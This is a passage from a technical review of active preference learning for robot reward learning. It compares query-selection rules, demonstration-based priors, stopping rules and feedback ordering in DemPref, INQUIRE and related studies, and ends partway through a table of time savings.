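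Under the shortcut prior, this redirection disappears. Both questions score 0.214 bits, so the choice between them is arbitrary. If the learner picks one at random, its question is worth 0.34 bits on average under the exact belief, compared with 0.473 bits for the better question.

The tie arises because, in this example, leaving out Z(w) has the same effect as inventing an answer to the most useful question. If a learner with the exact prior asks "P or S" and the person picks P, its belief becomes 0.776 for speed, 0.105 each for clearance and closeness, and 0.014 for slowness. The shortcut gives exactly these probabilities after the demonstration alone, so a learner using it assigns little value to asking the question.

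Volume removal does even worse with the shortcut prior. It selects "P or Q" or "R or S", which are the least informative of the real comparisons by the learner's estimate. Under this prior, the person probably cares only about speed, and the two options in each pair are equally fast. The two answers are therefore about equally likely, and volume removal gives high scores to such questions.

The learner avoids asking about whatever the prior makes it confident of, which helps only if that confidence is justified. Merker and colleagues argue that when demonstrations neglect some features, the standard prior inherits the errors, which the first queries have to correct before the learner can make progress. They edit the prior before the first query and don't change how queries are scored. They fit a Gaussian to samples from the belief, make it flat for features the person demonstrated poorly,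 and concentrate it near zero for features irrelevant to the task. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the poorly demonstrated features, so information gain selects trajectories that differ in those.

### Do the better scores help with real people?

Bıyık and colleagues compared volume removal and information gain on four simulated tasks: a simple linear system, driving, tossing an object into a basket, and the Fetch reaching task. They ran each experiment 100 times with randomly generated reward weights. To save computation, they generated 500,000 random queries in advance, measured their features once, and had the learner score the whole pool before each question.

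Choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning in all four tasks. The simulated people also picked the lower-reward trajectory less often, and the difference was largest in the early questions. This would be expected, because information gain can score questions differently while the belief is still nearly symmetrical.

They repeated the comparison with a third answer, "About Equal", which improved learning under both rules but did not close the gap between them. With the extra answer, identical trajectories no longer get the best volume removal score, but they come close. With the paper's settings, the model predicts "About Equal" for identical trajectories 46% of the time and each of the other answers 27% of the time, which scores 0.64 when the maximum for three answers is 0.67.

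The studies with people had 15 participants for driving and tossing and 12 for the physical Fetch arm. Participants first ranked the features by importance, to encourage consistent answers. Each then answered 30 questions in random order, 15 chosen by each rule, without knowing which rule had chosen which question. They rated the information gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In driving and tossing, they also said significantly less often that they couldn't tell the options in these questions apart.

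At the end of the driving and tossing sessions, participants compared two trajectories, each optimised for the weights learned from one rule's questions. They significantly preferred the one from information gain. This result matters more than the ratings of ease, since a question can be easy to answer without teaching the learner anything. Bıyık and colleagues left the Fetch arm out of this comparison because optimising its trajectories would have taken too long.

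The samples are small, but the results from simulations and from people agree, and there is a mathematical explanation for them. The size of the difference with a demonstration-based prior is less clear. Bıyık and colleagues describe no demonstrations in these experiments, so the learner apparently began with a uniform belief. Volume removal performs worst in that case, so a decent demonstration might narrow the gap.

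### Generating the options from the belief

When the learner chooses queries from a fixed pool, the prior can change which query scores highest, but not which queries are available. A pool of random trajectories may not include the behaviour needed to resolve a particular uncertainty about the reward. Palan and colleagues instead optimise the two trajectories in each query directly. This gives the learner far more possible queries, but their participants had to wait for each one.

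*CRED* uses the belief to decide which trajectories to create. The learner draws many weight vectors from the belief and keeps a smaller set that point in different directions. For each vector, it plans the trajectory that would be best if those weights were true. It then calculates the information gain of every pair of trajectories and shows the person the pair with the highest gain. Each option is therefore a good way to do the task under weights the person might plausibly have.

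Two different weight vectors can have the same best trajectory, and then the person's choice reveals nothing about which is right. In the two-feature example, the speed lover is equally happy with P and Q, and the person who likes passing close is equally happy with Q and S, so a planner could return Q for both. To avoid this, *CRED* also searches over environments, for instance by moving the objects on a table or changing a road's surface, until it finds one where the likely weights lead to clearly different behaviour. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) tried an earlier version on grid maps and street networks.

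In simulations with 10 sets of true weights per task, the correlation between the rewards *CRED* learned and the true rewards reached 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for carrying a cup over a table and 0.906 for delivering food through streets. In the landing task, the correlation passed 0.95 after only 4 questions. Generating trajectories from sampled weights but keeping the environment fixed did worse, as did changing the environment but planning only for the average weights. In the delivery task, though, random trajectories in random environments were competitive with *CRED*.

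People found those random trajectories harder to compare. In a study with 25 participants, the median rating for how easy it was to choose was 6 out of 7 for *CRED* and 4.5 for the random trajectories. Participants answered six questions per condition in each task. In the street task, the median correlation was 0.78 for *CRED* and 0.57 for random trajectories in random environments. In the table task, the medians were 0.97 and 0.75, but that difference was not statistically significant. The experimenters told participants what to prefer so that there was a true reward to compare against, and this probably made the answers more consistent.

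If *CRED* started from a demonstration-based prior instead of a uniform one, the sampled weights, and therefore the trajectories it offers, would reflect the demonstration from the first question. That should save the person from watching trajectories that only someone with the opposite preferences would want. The change would also make the method more dependent on the prior. If the prior gives the true weights very little probability, the learner will rarely plan a trajectory for them, whereas a random pool might contain a suitable one by chance.

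### Keeping the demonstration as an option

In the basic version of DemPref, the demonstration affects the questions only through the prior. Palan and colleagues found this unsatisfactory for robots with complicated controls, because the optimisation often stops at a pair of trajectories that are both poor and give the learner little information. They therefore introduced iterated correction, in which the learner shows the person the demonstration alongside two newly generated trajectories and asks for a ranking of all three. The top-ranked trajectory replaces the demonstration in the next query, so the person always has at least one reasonable option. If there are several demonstrations, the learner stores them, draws one at random for each query and replaces it with the winner.

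The learner models a ranking of three trajectories as two choices, in which the person picks the best of the three and then the better of the remaining two. The probability of the ranking is the product of the two Boltzmann probabilities. Three trajectories have six possible rankings, so an answer can carry up to 2.6 bits, compared with 1.6 if the person names only a favourite. Palan and colleagues tested rankings separately, without demonstrations, on the driving and lunar lander tasks. Ranking three trajectories worked as well as naming a favourite out of five.

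The test of iterated correction itself used the best and worst of 100 demonstrations generated for each task. Each run had one demonstration and 25 queries, and each condition had 8 runs. The table shows how many queries the basic method needed to match what iterated correction achieved in 10.

| Task | Good demonstration | Poor demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | about 20 | far more than 25 |
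| Lunar lander | about 15 | about 20 |

The improvement was statistically significant in every case except the lunar lander with a good demonstration. Iterated correction helped more when the demonstration was poor, which seems surprising because the method keeps including the demonstration in its queries. Palan and colleagues explain that volume removal tends to generate trajectories that differ a lot from each other. If the demonstration is already very good, any better trajectory has to resemble it, so volume removal is unlikely to generate one. A poor demonstration is much easier to beat, and the method stops including it in queries as soon as another trajectory beats it.

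However, the comparison doesn't separate the two changes. In iterated correction, people rank three trajectories, while in the basic method they choose between two, so part of the gain probably comes from getting more information from each answer. Ranking three trajectories also takes longer, which a count of queries doesn't measure. Palan and colleagues left iterated correction out of their user study, so these results come only from simulated people.

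### When to stop asking

Every question takes some of the person's time, so Bıyık and colleagues assign each query a penalty c(Q), measured in bits. The learner chooses the query with the largest I − c(Q), where I is the expected information gain, and stops asking when this difference is negative for every query.

An overconfident prior can make a learner stop asking questions too early, as well as choose the wrong ones. Suppose the learner in the two-feature example asks a question only if it expects to gain more than 0.23 bits from the answer. After the demonstration, a learner with the exact prior asks "P or S", from which it expects 0.473 bits. Whichever answer it gets, it expects only 0.214 bits from the best remaining question, so it stops. A learner with the shortcut prior expects only 0.214 bits from its best first question, so it asks nothing and keeps its belief that the person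 wants speed.

Bıyık and colleagues state that this rule is optimal. In their proof, they argue that a series of questions can't provide more information than the sum of what each question would provide if asked now, so if no question is worth asking now, no series is either. This is correct for a series fixed in advance, but the learner picks each question after hearing the previous answers, and a surprising answer can make a question more valuable.

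In the example, suppose the person has picked P over S, so the learner should stop under the rule. It asks "Q or R" anyway, at a net loss of 0.016 bits. There is a 79% chance that the person picks Q, as expected, and the learner then stops. But if the person picks R, speed and clearance become equally likely, at 0.44 each, and a second comparison of the same kind is now worth 0.473 bits, or 0.243 net. On average, the plan has a net gain of about 0.035 bits, so stopping wasn't optimal. The loss from stopping is small, and the rule is still a sensible approximation, but it is most likely to make the learner stop too early when the belief is confident and might be wrong.

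In tests with 100 simulated people per task, the rule stopped close to the point where the total information gained minus the total cost was highest. In the main tests, the cost was lower for questions in which one feature differed much more than the others, since those may be easier to interpret. The cost also included a constant, which Bıyık and colleagues tuned on a separate set of 100 simulated people by checking when the alignment score levelled off, which requires knowing the true weights. For a real person, the designer has no obvious way to decide how many bits a minute of their time is worth.

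### What the questions tell the person

People also judge from a robot's questions how well it has understood them. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2022) shows that questions chosen for information gain can mislead people about this. In the paper's example, a robot has already learned where to stack the dishes and is unsure only about how high to carry them. The most informative question compares a low path with a high one, but the high path may not stack the dishes at all. The robot ignores this because it has nothing more to learn about stacking, while the person watching thinks it still doesn't know where the dishes go.

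Their alternative adds a second term to the score. This term is higher when the average and spread of the features across a query's options match what the robot would do under its current belief. The options then differ mainly in what the robot has yet to learn. In a study with 10 people and three tasks, participants rated these questions as easier than questions chosen only for information gain (5.4 against 4.1 out of 7) and more revealing (5.2 against 3.1). The ratings of the final behaviour did not differ significantly.

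In a second study, 10 new participants could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready to stack dishes on its own. The robot was usually ready after two to four questions. When questions were chosen purely for information gain, participants never felt confident enough to stop and answered all 12. With the combined score, they stopped after about six. For these participants, the choice of questions made a larger practical difference than slightly faster learning would have, because faster learning saves no time if the user keeps answering questions after the robot is ready.

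Habibian and colleagues didn't use demonstrations, but a demonstration-based prior could plausibly make the confusion worse, because the robot starts with information it didn't get by asking questions. In the two-feature example, the person demonstrates a fast trajectory that passes close to the obstacle. The robot then asks them to choose between a fast trajectory with a wide berth and a slow one that passes close. This is the best question available, but neither option matches the demonstration, so the person could reasonably wonder whether the robot had learned from it. Iterated correction would have kept the demonstration as one of the options.

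## Should demonstrations always come first?

DemPref collects all its demonstrations before the first preference query. Theorem 2 of Bıyık and colleagues states that this order gives at least as much information about w as asking the same number of queries first and then collecting the same demonstrations. The theorem assumes that the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model and that the learner chooses queries by information gain.

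The reasoning is that a demonstration is equally good evidence whenever it arrives, because Bayes' rule multiplies the same likelihoods in any order, but a learner can use it to choose queries only after receiving it. Bıyık and colleagues add that the result extends to other sources of data, so a robot should use passive sources, which it cannot direct, before active ones.

### The proof

Let D be the demonstrations, q* the answers to queries that the learner chose after seeing D, and q̃ the answers to queries that it chose without D. I(w; D) is the information that the demonstrations give about w, and I(w; q | D) is what the answers add for a learner that already has D. The proof has three lines:

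I(w; D and q*) = I(w; D) + I(w; q* | D)

≥ I(w; D) + I(w; q̃ | D)

= I(w; q̃ and D)

The two equalities are the chain rule for information. The total information from two pieces of evidence is what the first provides plus what the second adds, and it is the same in either order. So the theorem depends entirely on the inequality, which means that queries chosen using the demonstrations add at least as much information as queries chosen without them.

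For a single query this is true by definition. After the demonstrations, the learner picks the query with the highest information gain under its current belief, so that query is at least as informative under that belief as the one it would have picked without them. The inequality also holds for a longer series if the learner plans the whole series optimally, with a follow-up for every possible answer. It could always ignore the demonstrations and ask what it would have asked without them, so the best plan is at least as good as that one.

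However, DemPref plans only one query ahead. Its first query after the demonstrations is at least as good as the alternative, but its second builds on a different first query, so the two together aren't guaranteed to be at least as good. With two or more queries, the inequality doesn't follow from how DemPref chooses them.

Shortly after Theorem 2, the paper acknowledges that choosing queries greedily by information gain has no theoretical guarantee, because information gain is not adaptive submodular, which means a query can become more valuable as other answers come in. The paper doesn't connect this to the theorem. It also states that the theorem still holds when each query has a cost, but that version relies on the same inequality.

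### An example where the demonstration should come last

A small example shows that the inequality can fail. The learner has six candidates for what the person wants and three possible yes/no questions, which the person always answers correctly. The person gives one of two demonstrations, X or Y, which the learner considers equally likely in advance.

| Candidate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
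| Belief at the start | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Belief after X | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Belief after Y | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Answer to A | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Answer to B | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Answer to C | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |

If answers have no noise, a yes/no question gives the most information on average when the probability of "yes" is one half. At the start, this is true of A and B, so each gives 1 bit. The probability of "yes" to C is 0.41, so C gives slightly less, 0.98 bits. The learner therefore asks A and B, in either order, and gets 2 bits because the four possible pairs of answers are equally likely.

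Now suppose the person demonstrates first and gives demonstration X. The probability of "yes" is then 0.48 for A and B and exactly 0.50 for C. C is more informative by about a thousandth of a bit, so the greedy learner asks C. But C overlaps with both A and B, so whichever of them the learner asks next adds only 0.79 bits, for a total of 1.79. Asking A and B would have given 2.00 bits. After demonstration Y, the learner asks A and B as before, and the order makes no difference.

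The demonstration itself provides 0.08 bits on average. In total, the learner gets 2.08 bits if it asks the questions first and 1.98 if it sees the demonstration first. The questions alone would have given it 2.00, so a learner that starts with the demonstration ends up, on average, slightly less informed than one that never sees it.

The numbers in the example were chosen to make this happen, and the example doesn't show how often it happens in practice. It does refute the general argument, which uses nothing specific to robots or rewards. The theorem could still be true in the setting DemPref uses, with linear rewards, Boltzmann choices and a belief that starts uniform over the unit ball, but it is unproved there.

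There is no obvious reason to expect the theorem to hold in that setting, though. A little noise in the answers wouldn't make it hold, since it changes each question's value only slightly. Linear rewards wouldn't be enough by themselves either. With six features, and six candidate rewards that each depend on a different one, a suitable pair of trajectories can split the candidates in any way.

The proof also assumes that the person would give the same demonstration before the questions as after them. That seems doubtful for real people. Someone who has just compared fifteen pairs of robot trajectories may have a clearer idea of what they want, or of what the arm can do, and so give a better demonstration. This is one reason to ask the questions first, and the theorem cannot account for it.

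### How much does the order matter in practice?

Bıyık and colleagues tested the order of demonstrations and queries on their simulated linear system, driving, tossing and Fetch reaching tasks, with 100 random sets of true weights. One learner received a single demonstration and then chose 15 queries. Another chose its 15 queries without the demonstration, and after each answer the researchers computed what its belief would have been with the demonstration added. A third never received a demonstration.

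The learner without a demonstration had a much lower alignment score than the other two, especially after only a few queries. The other two differed only slightly, but the one that received the demonstration first consistently scored higher. The gap was smallest in the Fetch task, perhaps because it has only three features.

This comparison is well designed because, after any given number of queries, both learners have the same demonstration and the same number of answers, and differ only in whether the demonstration influenced the questions. The small gap between them suggests that, in these tasks, a demonstration helps mostly through the evidence it contains, and much less by improving the questions.

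Some details of the set-up probably made the gap larger than usual. The demonstration was the best trajectory for the simulated person in a pool of 500,000 queries, so it had none of the faults of a joystick demonstration. Bıyık and colleagues also used only one demonstration because, with more, the two orders gave almost the same results.

Other details probably made the gap smaller. The learner chose from a fixed pool of random queries, so it could not use the demonstration to create new ones. The paper's formula for the prior also leaves out the normalising constant Z(w), and in the two-feature example that omission alone kept the learner from identifying the best query.

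The results support putting the demonstration first as a rule of thumb. Bıyık and colleagues say the results validate the theorem numerically, which is too strong. One order can do better on average over 100 random people even if the greedy learner sometimes does worse with it. The experiment also measured alignment, whereas the theorem is about information.

### Letting the learner choose the type of feedback

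The theorem applies only to demonstrations that the robot has no control over. If the robot can choose when to request a demonstration or its starting position, the demonstration is another kind of query. Bıyık and colleagues note that when the robot can actively query several sources, the best order may depend on how informative each one is and how much effort it takes.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes a way to compare types of feedback. It treats every type as a choice from a set of options, just as DemPref does with demonstrations and preference queries. For example, a person who switches the robot off has chosen that over letting it carry on. The Boltzmann model gives the probability of each choice, so the learner can calculate the expected information gain of each type of feedback and ask for the type with the highest.

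In the two-feature example, whether a demonstration is the more informative first query depends on how many features each candidate gives weight to. The four original candidates each gave weight to only one feature, either speed or clearance. Under the uniform starting belief, a demonstration is then worth 0.473 bits, the same as the question "P or S". Suppose instead that every candidate gives weight to both features, with weights of (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) or (−1, −1), ignoring the limit on their length. The best comparison is still worth 0.473 bits, but a demonstration is now worth 0.946 bits because it provides evidence about speed and clearance at the same time. This advantage is likely to grow with the number of features people care about.

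Jeon and colleagues tested the idea in mazes of 25 by 25 squares, where the reward depended on the squares' red, green and blue values. The learner could ask for demonstrations, comparisons or both over 10 rounds, and they averaged the results over 50 true rewards. Demonstrations narrowed down the reward quickly and then stopped helping much. Comparisons worked more slowly but eventually narrowed it down further. A learner that could choose between the two did well throughout, and it was best to ask for demonstrations early and comparisons later. Jeon and colleagues conclude that this supports the fixed order in DemPref.

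The demonstrations probably stopped helping because the simulated teacher was perfect. A perfect teacher shows only the best route, so its demonstrations cannot tell apart two rewards that have the same best route everywhere, whereas a comparison between two worse routes can.

The test is weaker evidence for putting demonstrations first than it looks. The paper proposes choosing feedback by information gain, but its experiment used the volume of candidate rewards that would remain afterwards. It averaged this volume over the possible responses for demonstrations but took the worst case for comparisons. The worst case is never smaller than the average, so the rule is biased towards demonstrations unless a comparison would split the candidates evenly, which makes the two equal.

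They also point out that when the person decides which kind of feedback to give, the decision is itself evidence. Someone who hits the off switch could have made a small correction instead, so the robot was probably doing something quite bad.

### INQUIRE

Fitzgerald and colleagues' INQUIRE algorithm uses information gain to choose the type of feedback. It can request a demonstration, a preference between two trajectories, a correction of a trajectory the robot just carried out, or a good-or-bad rating of that trajectory. Before each request, it finds the most informative query of each type and selects the best one overall. All four calculations use the same table of exponentiated rewards, which keeps the computation manageable.

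They tested INQUIRE in four simulated domains, with 20 queries per run:

| Domain | What INQUIRE asked for, ignoring costs |
|---|---|
| Parameter estimation | corrections for the first 14 to 18 queries, then preferences |
| Linear dynamical system | one demonstration, then preferences |
| Lunar lander | one demonstration, then mostly preferences, with occasional demonstrations |
| Pizza topping arrangement | one demonstration, then preferences |

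Fitzgerald and colleagues didn't allow demonstrations in the parameter estimation domain, where the learner has to guess a list of eight numbers, because a demonstration would have given it the answer. In the other three domains, INQUIRE followed DemPref's order, demonstrations first, without being programmed to. This is better evidence for starting with a demonstration than the theorem is, because INQUIRE could have chosen another order.

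INQUIRE's behavior is also evidence for using very few demonstrations, since it usually requested one and then switched to other types of query. Fitzgerald and colleagues explain that several demonstrations from the same starting position are likely to be very similar, if not identical, so the later ones add little.

INQUIRE also learned more accurate rewards than DemPref, on average across the domains. Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute this to INQUIRE choosing the type of feedback as it goes instead of following a fixed plan. But their version of DemPref differed from INQUIRE in two other ways. It always took three demonstrations, which is wasteful when every query has to start from the same position, and INQUIRE's lead was clearest in that condition. It also chose its preference queries by volume removal, which does worse than information gain even when preferences are the only type of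 feedback available.

A fairer baseline would take one demonstration and then choose preference queries by information gain. In the linear system and the pizza task, that baseline would ask for the same types of feedback in the same order as INQUIRE, so there might be little or no difference between them. The experiment doesn't show how much INQUIRE gains from being able to choose the type of feedback.

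The simulated teacher was also unusually reliable. It demonstrated by picking the best trajectory from a large random sample, and it never chose the worse option in a comparison. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledge that real people make different kinds of mistakes with different types of feedback, and suggest giving each type its own β. Giving unreliable demonstrations a lower β would reduce their expected information gain, so the learner might well start with another type of feedback.

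### What if demonstrations cost more?

INQUIRE can also account for how much effort each type of feedback requires. Fitzgerald and colleagues assigned illustrative effort scores of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a preference and 5 to a good-or-bad verdict. INQUIRE divides the information gain by the logarithm of the effort score.

With these costs, the method requested a wider mix of feedback and many more verdicts. In the linear system, it requested verdicts at the start, so the demonstration no longer reliably came first. Costs can therefore change the best order even if demonstrations are the most informative type of feedback.

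INQUIRE divides information gain by the logarithm of the cost, which greatly reduces the penalty on demonstrations. A demonstration costs four times as much as a verdict, but its divisor is only 1.86 times as large. In the version of the two-feature example where everyone cares about both features, dividing by the cost itself gives a tie between a demonstration (0.946/20) and the best comparison (0.473/10). Dividing by the logarithm puts the demonstration ahead, at 0.32 against 0.21.

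The result also depends on the unit of cost. If the designer multiplies every cost by 10, the ratio between a demonstration and a verdict falls from 1.86 to 1.35, even though the relative effort is the same. Dividing by the cost itself would avoid this. Subtracting the cost, as Bıyık and colleagues do for queries, would also work, as long as the designer converts costs into bits consistently.

Demonstrations and preferences are also harder to compare when they teach the robot different things. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) includes a baseline in which the robot can ask what the person prefers or ask for a demonstration of a skill it lacks. The baseline values a preference query by its information gain, and a skill demonstration by how much it would raise the robot's chance of completing the current and later tasks safely. These two values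 and the costs are all in different units, so the designers had to tune a scaling factor. This is less of a problem in DemPref and INQUIRE, because every type of feedback gives information about the same w.

### Learners that start differently

Callaghan (2023) followed up on INQUIRE in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* and found that the order also depends on what the learner estimates. One learner estimated only the reward weights, while another also estimated the ideal value of each feature, such as how fast the person wants a lander to descend. In a simulated pizza task, the learner that estimated only weights mostly kept asking for demonstrations. The other started with demonstrations and then switched to preferences, much like DemPref.

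Choosing the type of feedback by information gain didn't always lead to a better result. When the simulated teacher's reward had the same form as the learner's, the learner with ideal values reached an average final score of 0.998 out of 1 from demonstrations alone. It reached 0.926 when it chose by information gain, although this varied a lot between the 10 sessions, and 0.839 from preferences alone. The teacher's demonstrations were near-perfect and took no effort, which are the best possible conditions for using demonstrations alone.

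Callaghan then ran a study with 11 people, who each taught both learners two tasks in 10 rounds. In the lunar lander task, the learner that estimated only weights mostly asked for corrections, then preferences, and it got worse as the sessions went on. In simulations of the same task, both learners had nearly always asked for demonstrations.

The difference came mainly from the set of available trajectories. Generating new trajectories took minutes, so Callaghan used a stored set of 2,200 for the study. When he reran the simulations with the stored set, the learners' choices looked much like those in the study. The information gain of a demonstration depends on which alternatives the model assumes the person could have shown, so a decision made to save computing time can change which type of feedback comes first.

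Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, let the robot choose among a wider range of formats, including approval, corrections, rankings, demonstrated actions and gaze. The robot must learn which of its actions have harmful side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to its goal. It rates each format by its past results, the effort it requires and the probability that the person will respond, with a bonus for formats it has rarely tried. It therefore learns which formats are useful by trying them, instead of predicting their usefulness from a belief over reward weights.

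They also tested pairs of formats in a fixed order, and the best order differed between tasks. When pushing a box around hazards, the robot did better on a small budget with demonstrated actions before corrections, but in a task where some damage to vases was unavoidable, it did better with corrections first. This doesn't contradict Theorem 2, because the demonstrated actions aren't passive when the robot picks the situations in which it asks for them. But it is evidence against a general rule that demonstrations should come first. The feedback was simulated in three of the four test tasks and came from recordings of people playing an Atari game in the fourth. The method also assumes that people's feedback is accurate whenever they give it.

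Merker and colleagues argue against asking for another demonstration after a poor one, because it puts the burden back on someone who has already struggled to show what they want. Their robot instead asks preference queries about the neglected features. A learner that chooses by information gain would make the same decision only if its model predicted that a second demonstration would probably neglect the same features. The standard Boltzmann model doesn't predict this, because it treats the person's mistakes as independent from one demonstration to the next.

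All of these calculations rely on the learner's probabilities, so a badly wrong belief can lead the learner to request the wrong type of feedback as well as ask the wrong question. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes choosing the request whose least helpful possible response would still reduce the possible error the most. An overconfident prior cannot distort this choice, because the rule doesn't average over a belief. However, the rule gives full weight to very unlikely responses, and it cannot use a demonstration to judge which responses those are.

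## How many questions does a demonstration save in experiments?

The most direct measurement comes from a simulation by Palan and colleagues (2019), which Bıyık and colleagues reported again in the longer journal version. One demonstration saved 10 to 25 preference queries, depending on the task. No one seems to have published a measurement with real people, and the saving in time is probably less impressive than the saving in queries.

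### The main simulation

The simulation had three tasks. In the first, a car drives down a highway, and the features are its distance from the lane centre, speed, heading and distance to other cars. In the second, a lunar lander must land on a pad, and the features are its average distance from the pad, angle, velocity and final distance from the pad. The third is the Fetch arm's reaching task, with its three features.

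For each task, Palan and colleagues chose one set of true reward weights for a simulated person. A planner that knew these weights searched for trajectories with the highest possible reward, and the trajectories it found served as demonstrations. The learner received zero, one or three demonstrations, then chose its queries by volume removal. The simulated person answered according to the Boltzmann model. Each condition had eight runs. The researchers left out iterated correction so that only the starting belief differed between conditions.

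They took the alignment score that the learner reached with one demonstration and 10 queries, and reported how many queries a learner without a demonstration needed to match it:

| Task | Queries after one demonstration | Queries without a demonstration | Queries saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Lunar lander | 10 | 35 | 25 |
| Reaching arm | 10 | 20 | 10 |

These savings are about as large as expected if the learner mainly learns from the demonstration which features are good and which are bad. At a quarter of a bit per answer, learning this from answers alone would take about 12 answers for three features and about 16 for four.

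Extra demonstrations helped much less than the first. With three demonstrations instead of one, the learner improved faster on the lunar lander, but on driving the advantage disappeared after about 10 queries. On the reaching arm, three did worse than one but better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of the demonstrations on that task. They recommend a single demonstration as the reliable choice.

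### How reliable are the figures?

Only the figure for the reaching arm fits the described design. Both versions state that the learner asked 25 queries, yet both report that without a demonstration it needed 30 on driving and 35 on the lunar lander. The runs without a demonstration may have gone on for longer, or the researchers may have extrapolated, but neither paper explains. If those runs stopped at 25, they show only that the learner without a demonstration hadn't caught up by then, which still means a saving of more than 15 queries on both driving and the lander.

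Small differences in accuracy can also become large differences in the query count, because learning curves flatten as answers accumulate. If the learner without a demonstration gains 0.005 in alignment per query near the target, an error of 0.05 in its average score would change the count by 10 queries, which is the entire saving on the reaching arm. Palan and colleagues describe the improvement from one demonstration as significant on all three tasks, so the demonstration probably did help. With eight runs per condition, the exact number of queries saved is much less certain.

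The eight runs also shared the same true weights, which Bıyık and colleagues describe as hand-tuned to give reasonable performance. The runs therefore show how much the results vary with the simulated person's noisy answers and the learner's random samples, but not how much they would vary between people who want different things.

The demonstrations were probably better than most people could give, because they came from a planner that knew the true reward, accounted for every feature and didn't have to use a joystick. This probably makes the simulation overestimate how many questions a real person's demonstration would save.

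The choice of baseline could also have inflated the saving. Volume removal is a weak way to choose queries, especially from a uniform belief, so the learner without a demonstration would probably have needed fewer than 30, 35 and 20 queries if it had chosen them by information gain. The learner with a demonstration would have improved too, so it isn't clear how much the difference would shrink.

The benefit doesn't depend on hand-picked weights or on volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues used neither in their experiment on the order of demonstrations and queries, and the learner without a demonstration still lagged well behind. However, they report only alignment score curves for this experiment and don't say how many queries the demonstration saved.

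That experiment also gave the demonstration much more influence. The rationality coefficient for demonstrations, β, was 0.2 instead of the paper's usual 0.02, because the demonstration contained no human control errors. In DemPref's formula, multiplying β by ten raises the odds from a demonstration to the tenth power. A demonstration that favours one candidate over another by 2 to 1 at β = 0.02 favours it by 1,024 to 1 at β = 0.2. Bıyık and colleagues do not report how the saving changes with β.

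Bıyık's doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), also reports the figures of 30, 35 and 20, but they come from the same experiment. No independent group seems to have published a replication.

### What a high alignment score leaves out

A learner can get a high alignment score from the signs of the person's weights alone, with no information about how much each feature matters. The goal-minded person in the reaching example has weights of −0.8 for distance to the goal, −0.4 for height and 0.4 for distance to the box. If the learner's belief is spread evenly over the eighth of the ball where all three signs are correct, the score is already 0.82.

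This suggests a baseline that neither paper tested. An engineer who includes distance to the goal as a feature usually knows that people want it to be small, and could give the learner the sign of that feature's weight in advance. A demonstration would then save fewer queries, because the learner would no longer need it to rule out people who want the gripper far from the goal. The engineer can't do this for every feature, since some people want a car to drive faster and others want it to drive slower. But all three signs are fairly obvious for the reaching arm, so providing them might have saved some of the 10 queries without a demonstration.

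Weights that are close to the truth can also produce the wrong behaviour. Suppose the learner swaps the importance of the goal and the box, and learns weights of −0.4, −0.4 and 0.8. Their cosine similarity to the true weights is 0.83. If the goal is just beyond the box, moving the gripper 1 decimetre closer to the goal also brings it 1 decimetre closer to the box. Under the true weights, this move gains 0.8 and loses 0.4, so the arm should make it. Under the learned weights, it gains 0.4 and loses 0.8, so the arm stays where it is.

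Something like this happened to the participants whose robot learned to avoid the box but never tried to reach the goal. An error of the same size in another direction might not visibly change the robot's behavior. The number of queries saved, measured by alignment, therefore only roughly indicates how much sooner the robot would do the task well.

### The study with 15 people

Palan and colleagues also had 15 people, six of whom had some experience in robotics, train the physical Fetch arm. Each person trained it with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 preference queries, and with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, using five demonstrations and no queries. They controlled the arm from a keyboard after some time to practise, and the researchers varied which method came first.

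The robot then learned in simulation to maximize each of the two rewards. For each system, the participant watched the real arm carry out three trajectories in a different layout from the one used for training. Participants rated each system on a 7-point scale and then compared the two.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Which robot did the task better? | DemPref, p = 0.0201 |
| Which system would you rather use for a similar task? | DemPref, p = 0.0201 |
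| Was it easy to train the robot? | no significant difference, p = 0.297 |

In separate ratings, participants also gave DemPref's robot significantly higher marks for accomplishing the task. Ratings for ease were similar, which is surprising because many participants had trouble with the keyboard and DemPref required only a fifth as many demonstrations. Waiting about 45 seconds for each query probably cancelled out some of that advantage, and one participant found the queries hard to understand.

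This is reasonable evidence that preference queries are worth adding to a demonstration, but not of how many queries the demonstration saved, because nobody in the study answered queries without demonstrating first. Measuring the saving would have required a third condition, with no demonstrations and perhaps 25 or 30 queries, and neither version of the paper includes one.

The study gives some reason to doubt that savings in simulation carry over to people. Palan and colleagues chose the amounts of feedback so that a simulated person's alignment score would be similar under both systems, but real participants clearly preferred DemPref. One possible reason is that their keyboard demonstrations were worse than the simulated ones, which would hurt the other system because it relied on five demonstrations. Another is that systems with similar alignment scores can behave very differently. The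 study can't distinguish between these explanations.

In the same calibration, which was done in simulation, 15 queries helped the learner about as much as four additional demonstrations, so each additional demonstration was worth a little under four queries. The first demonstration on the reaching arm was worth 10 queries. This fits the weak results with three demonstrations, and it means that multiplying the saving from one demonstration by the number of demonstrations would overestimate the total.

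### Queries saved and minutes saved

Counting only queries treats the demonstration as free. For the person, a fairer measure is the total time spent on demonstrating, answering and waiting.

Neither version of the DemPref paper reports how long a demonstration or an answer took. In a study in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), people choosing signals for a robot took an average of 27 seconds per query. This is only a rough estimate for the reaching arm and could easily be off by a factor of two, because the task and interface were different. Adding DemPref's 45-second wait brings the total to 72 seconds per query.

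| Task | Queries saved | Time saved without waiting | Time saved with a 45-second wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 20 | 9 minutes | 24 minutes |
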